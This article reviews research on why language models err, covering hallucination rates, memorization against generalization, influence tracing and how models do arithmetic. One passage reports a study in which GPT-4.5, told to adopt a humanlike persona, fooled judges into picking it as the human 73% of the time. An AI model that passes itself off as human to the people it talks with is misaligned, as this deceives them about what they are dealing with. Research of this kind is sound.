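A model that lacks an answer can guess or decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this situation, which it calls the hallucination rate. In simplified form:

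rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

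These rates are the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 10 and declines the other 10 has a rate of 50%, although only 10 of its 100 replies are false. The rate therefore reflects caution more than knowledge. The survey cites evidence that models with around 50 billion parameters could already judge, to some extent, whether their own factual answers were correct. The wide range among today's systems probably reflects how developers train them to respond when they are unsure.

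### Whether people can recognize model-written text

People could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In another study, special instructions and examples raised accuracy only to about 55%. Graduate students in artificial intelligence, tested with smaller models, could find the point in a passage where a model had taken over from a human writer 23% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

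People correctly expected human writing to make more sense and repeat itself less than the models' writing. But Chang and Bergen also describe a study in which people took correct grammar, short words and common word pairs as signs of a human author, when all three were more typical of the models. Longer texts were easier to identify as human or machine-written. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

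## Evidence from training data and model internals on why models err

Chang and Bergen attribute many of the model errors they survey to how models extend patterns from their training text to new text. A model under-generalizes when it applies a pattern too weakly or to too few cases, and over-generalizes when it applies a pattern too strongly or where it doesn't belong. Researchers can't tell from behavioral tests alone whether this explanation is right, so they have also compared models' answers with their training text and examined the models' internals.

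### Competing patterns

Every model has to generalize, because most sentences it processes are new. At one extreme, a model could store each training example word for word and have no useful prediction for any other text. At the other extreme, it could always predict a common word such as "the", or predict from the current token alone, as a bigram model does.

Real models fall between these extremes, and several patterns can affect the same prediction. In "The girl who had three dogs play accordion", the common word pair "dogs play" competes with the agreement rule. Suppose, as a simplification, that the two patterns contribute independently:

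odds of "plays" over "play" = odds from the word pair × odds from the agreement rule

Suppose also that "play" is four times as likely as "plays" right after "dogs", so the word pair multiplies the odds of "plays" by 1/4. If the agreement rule favors "plays" by 12 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1 for "plays", and the model is right. If the model has learned the rule only weakly for this verb, at 2 to 1, the combined odds are 1 to 2, and "play" wins. The word pair has the same strength in both cases but decides the outcome only when the rule is too weak. Chang and Bergen note that many over-generalizations may arise this way.

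Chang and Bergen also attribute errors in facts and arithmetic to learning too narrowly. For example, a model may recall a fact in one sentence but not in a paraphrase, or add only numbers that are common in text. When this knowledge fails, models often fall back on a broad pattern, such as predicting words related to those in the prompt. Chang and Bergen consider failures on negation and implied meaning more severe. They suggest that predicting text may not provide the experience of the world and of conversation that a learner needs to avoid some of these failures.

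Social bias fits the over-generalization account less well, because the biased pattern may exist in the training text. Chang and Bergen still call it over-generalization because they think models should not extend such patterns, even when the text supports them. By that standard, a model can predict English well and still err.

### What the account predicts

Almost any wrong answer fits one of the two labels, and the "dogs play" error fits both. To predict errors, a researcher has to know which patterns compete in a sentence and how strongly the model has learned each one. Frequency in the training text is a rough guide, as it was for BERT's agreement errors.

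Changing the sentence can help separate the causes of an error. If a model chooses "play" after "The girl who had three dogs" but not after "The girl who had a dog", the nearby plural is probably responsible. If it chooses "play" both times, the problem is more likely to be the verb.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, a later paper by Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), adds evidence for the idea of over-generalization. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, with different random starting points and the text in a different order. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens it generated were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of its completions contained the phrase "of the first". The researchers also compared its predictions with those of n-gram models, which use only the last few tokens. Its predictions were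 closest to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, and then to predictions based on sequences of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order.

Simple statistics also predicted which words the fully trained models would assign low probabilities. Word frequency accounted for 27% of the variation in how improbable the models rated each word in a test text. Adding the word's probability given the four preceding tokens raised this to 59%, and adding four other features raised it only to 61%. However, a low probability is not necessarily an error, since even a perfect model would often assign low probabilities to rare words.

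Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of stages in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Larger models moved further away from the short sequences as training went on. Across all the models and training stages, a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. That figure is still compatible with many errors of the "dogs play" kind, because local patterns seldom conflict with grammatical rules in ordinary text.

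Patterns learned early in training also remain in the network after its behavior has changed. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen looked for the smallest part of a trained model that could make bigram predictions by itself. They trained a filter to switch off as many parameters as possible while keeping the output close to those predictions. About 10 million were enough in every model they tested, up to 1 billion parameters. In the largest model, 0.17% of the parameters (excluding token embeddings) produced predictions that had a 0.96 correlation with the bigram model's.

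When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram part of a trained model, the model wrote incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of random parameters had almost no effect. In the billion-parameter model, the bigram part came closest to a bigram model more than 2,000 training steps after the whole model did. The model was therefore still learning bigram predictions after its overall behavior had become less like a bigram model's.

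These experiments make it plausible that a trained model contains something that favors "play" after "dogs", even if the rest of the network usually overrides it. They do not establish that this preference causes agreement errors. Weakening the bigram part slightly and checking whether those errors become rarer would test this directly. The models were also small. GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

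### General rules or more memorized cases

Larger models usually do better, and this could be because they learn better general rules or because they memorize more individual cases. Chang and Bergen write that "the memorization case appears more likely". They note that models do best on verb forms, facts, word meanings and sums that are common in the training text, which could mean either that a model needs many examples to learn a rule or that it stores examples one by one. As evidence for memorization, they point out that even large models change their answers when the wording changes, which a model with a general rule should not do.

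But a partly general rule would produce the same result. Suppose a model has learned to add any two-digit numbers, but only in the format "23 + 45 =". It can solve sums it has never seen, so it has not memorized them. It still fails when someone asks "What do 23 and 45 make?", and it does best on the formats that were common in training. BERT is a real example. It could apply the agreement rule to new subject-verb pairs but had trouble with rare verbs.

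The effects of size are also less regular than the memorization hypothesis suggests. Chang and Bergen report unexpectedly large gains beyond 175 billion parameters in arithmetic, predicting proverbs and putting events in logical order, but only slight gains in logical reasoning beyond about 10 billion. Larger models learned roughly everything smaller ones did and more, but on some examples, models with over 5 billion parameters got worse during training before they improved.

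On some tasks, performance falls as models grow to 175 billion parameters and then suddenly recovers in larger models. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling. Many of these tasks include a distractor, an easier task that medium-sized models learn and the largest can ignore. For example, if a set of yes-or-no questions all contain "not", a small model might answer at random and get half of them right. A medium-sized model might answer as if "not" were missing and get most of them wrong, while a large one takes the word into account. This fall and recovery looks more like a model applying a pattern too widely and then learning where it doesn't apply than like a model memorizing more cases.

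### Comparing answers with the training text

Testing the memorization hypothesis directly requires access to what a model was trained on. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters and a public training text of about 207 billion tokens. They matched related phrases from questions and their correct answers and counted how often both occurred in the same document:

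P(answer phrase | question phrase) = times both occur in one document / times the question phrase occurs

They then measured how closely the phrase rankings based on these values matched those based on the models' own probabilities. On trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35, the highest for any task, and it grew with model size. On exam questions that mainly required knowledge, it was above 0.25 but fell in larger models. Translation and school mathematics problems showed no significant correlation. Larger models also produced more translations with phrase pairs that never occurred together in a training document.

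Wang and colleagues conclude that memorization matters most for simple factual tasks and generalization for harder ones. Their evidence on mathematics is weak because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. They also define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so any drop in the correlation counts as more generalization, even though a model that answered at random would also have a low correlation. The trivia result is ambiguous because a model might generalize better about topics on which it has seen more text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss why scores rise with the amount of relevant training text.

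They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions that came before the questions. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters answered 17% of trivia questions correctly when the instructions used phrases common in its training text, and 9% when they used rare ones. Familiar wording seems to make facts easier to recall, as one would expect from the survey.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked a similar measure during the training of Pythia models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The match with word sequences in the training text peaked partway through, then leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on trivia questions kept rising. Memorizing short sequences therefore cannot fully explain the results, even for trivia. But 72% of the sequences the measure relied on had four tokens or fewer,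 so it would miss facts a model had memorized from words further apart.

Li and colleagues also studied post-training and found that fine-tuning on sample responses or people's preferences improved results on material similar to the training data but made models less robust on other material. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers increased rewards but made the models' answers less varied. Post-training can add narrow patterns of its own, so its effect on generalization probably depends on the method.

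### Which documents influence an answer

Counting phrases cannot show whether a particular document affected an answer. The most direct test would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the results, but this is far too expensive for large models. Researchers instead estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how each parameter would have to change to make a text more probable. In simplified form:

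influence of a document on an answer ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Here g is the gradient for each text, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sensitive the model's overall performance is to each parameter. A document has high influence if learning from it would make the answer more probable.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method to a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire training text of 160 billion tokens. The passages that most influenced a factual answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. Some only strengthened general expectations, for example about common names or the kind of answer a question calls for. With larger models and more training text, the influential passages stated the fact more often. This fits the survey's view that larger models memorize more, at least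 for facts.

Memorizing facts is not a fault, however, because a model could not work out where Dante was born from a general rule. Reasoning is a better test of the hypothesis. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer.

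The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even when the researchers counted answers spread over several documents. Answers missing from the sample could be part of the reason, but for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the answer to a step and had little influence.

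The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions tended to show how to solve a type of problem. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that explained the calculation in code or formulas. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers.

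Ruis and colleagues sampled only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so more influential documents may lie outside the sample. They think it unlikely that the models depend on documents rare enough to be missing from it for simple arithmetic. They also left out the influence of fine-tuning, although they used fine-tuned models to write the answers. A more important limit for explaining errors is that they chose mathematical tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate. Their results are good evidence that models can learn general procedures, but models may still rely on memorized cases in tasks they do badly.

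### How models do arithmetic

A model could also solve arithmetic problems without either memorizing them or using one general method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a mechanism in four models, including Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity in one part of the network with that part's activity on another problem. They counted the part as important if this changed the answer.

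In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most correct answers. A neuron is a single value that a layer computes. Many responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more probable. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. No single neuron determined the answer, but together they favored 158 over the alternatives.

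Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It differs from memorization, because each heuristic covers many sums, including new ones, and from the column method children learn at school, which works for numbers of any length. To check that the heuristics mattered, the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less.

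They also looked at why the model got some sums wrong. In those cases, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Too few heuristics was not the reason, since the wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average than the right ones. The weaker support matches one part of Chang and Bergen's definition of under-generalization, in which a model applies the right pattern too weakly.

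The experiment tested base models that answered without writing out any steps. Their tokens could also contain several digits, which makes the column method harder to learn. Models that split numbers into single digits or write out their steps might use a different mechanism.

### Behavior and mechanism

Chang and Bergen use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to relate behavioral studies of language models to studies of their internals. They place behavioral studies roughly at the computational level, which concerns what a system does, and studies of internals at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps and internal representations it uses to do it. Marr's third level, implementation, concerns the physical machinery.

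Experiments can link a model's internals to its behavior by changing the internals and observing how the behavior changes. The survey cites work that changed particular facts a model produced by altering selected parameters. Chang and Bergen suggest using similar methods to study under- and over-generalization.

A model's behavior alone is often consistent with several explanations. A model that adds using many heuristics and one that uses column addition could give the same answers to short sums, and might differ only on longer or less common ones. A model can also give a word the same probability at two points in training, first because the word is common and later because it fits the meaning of the sentence.
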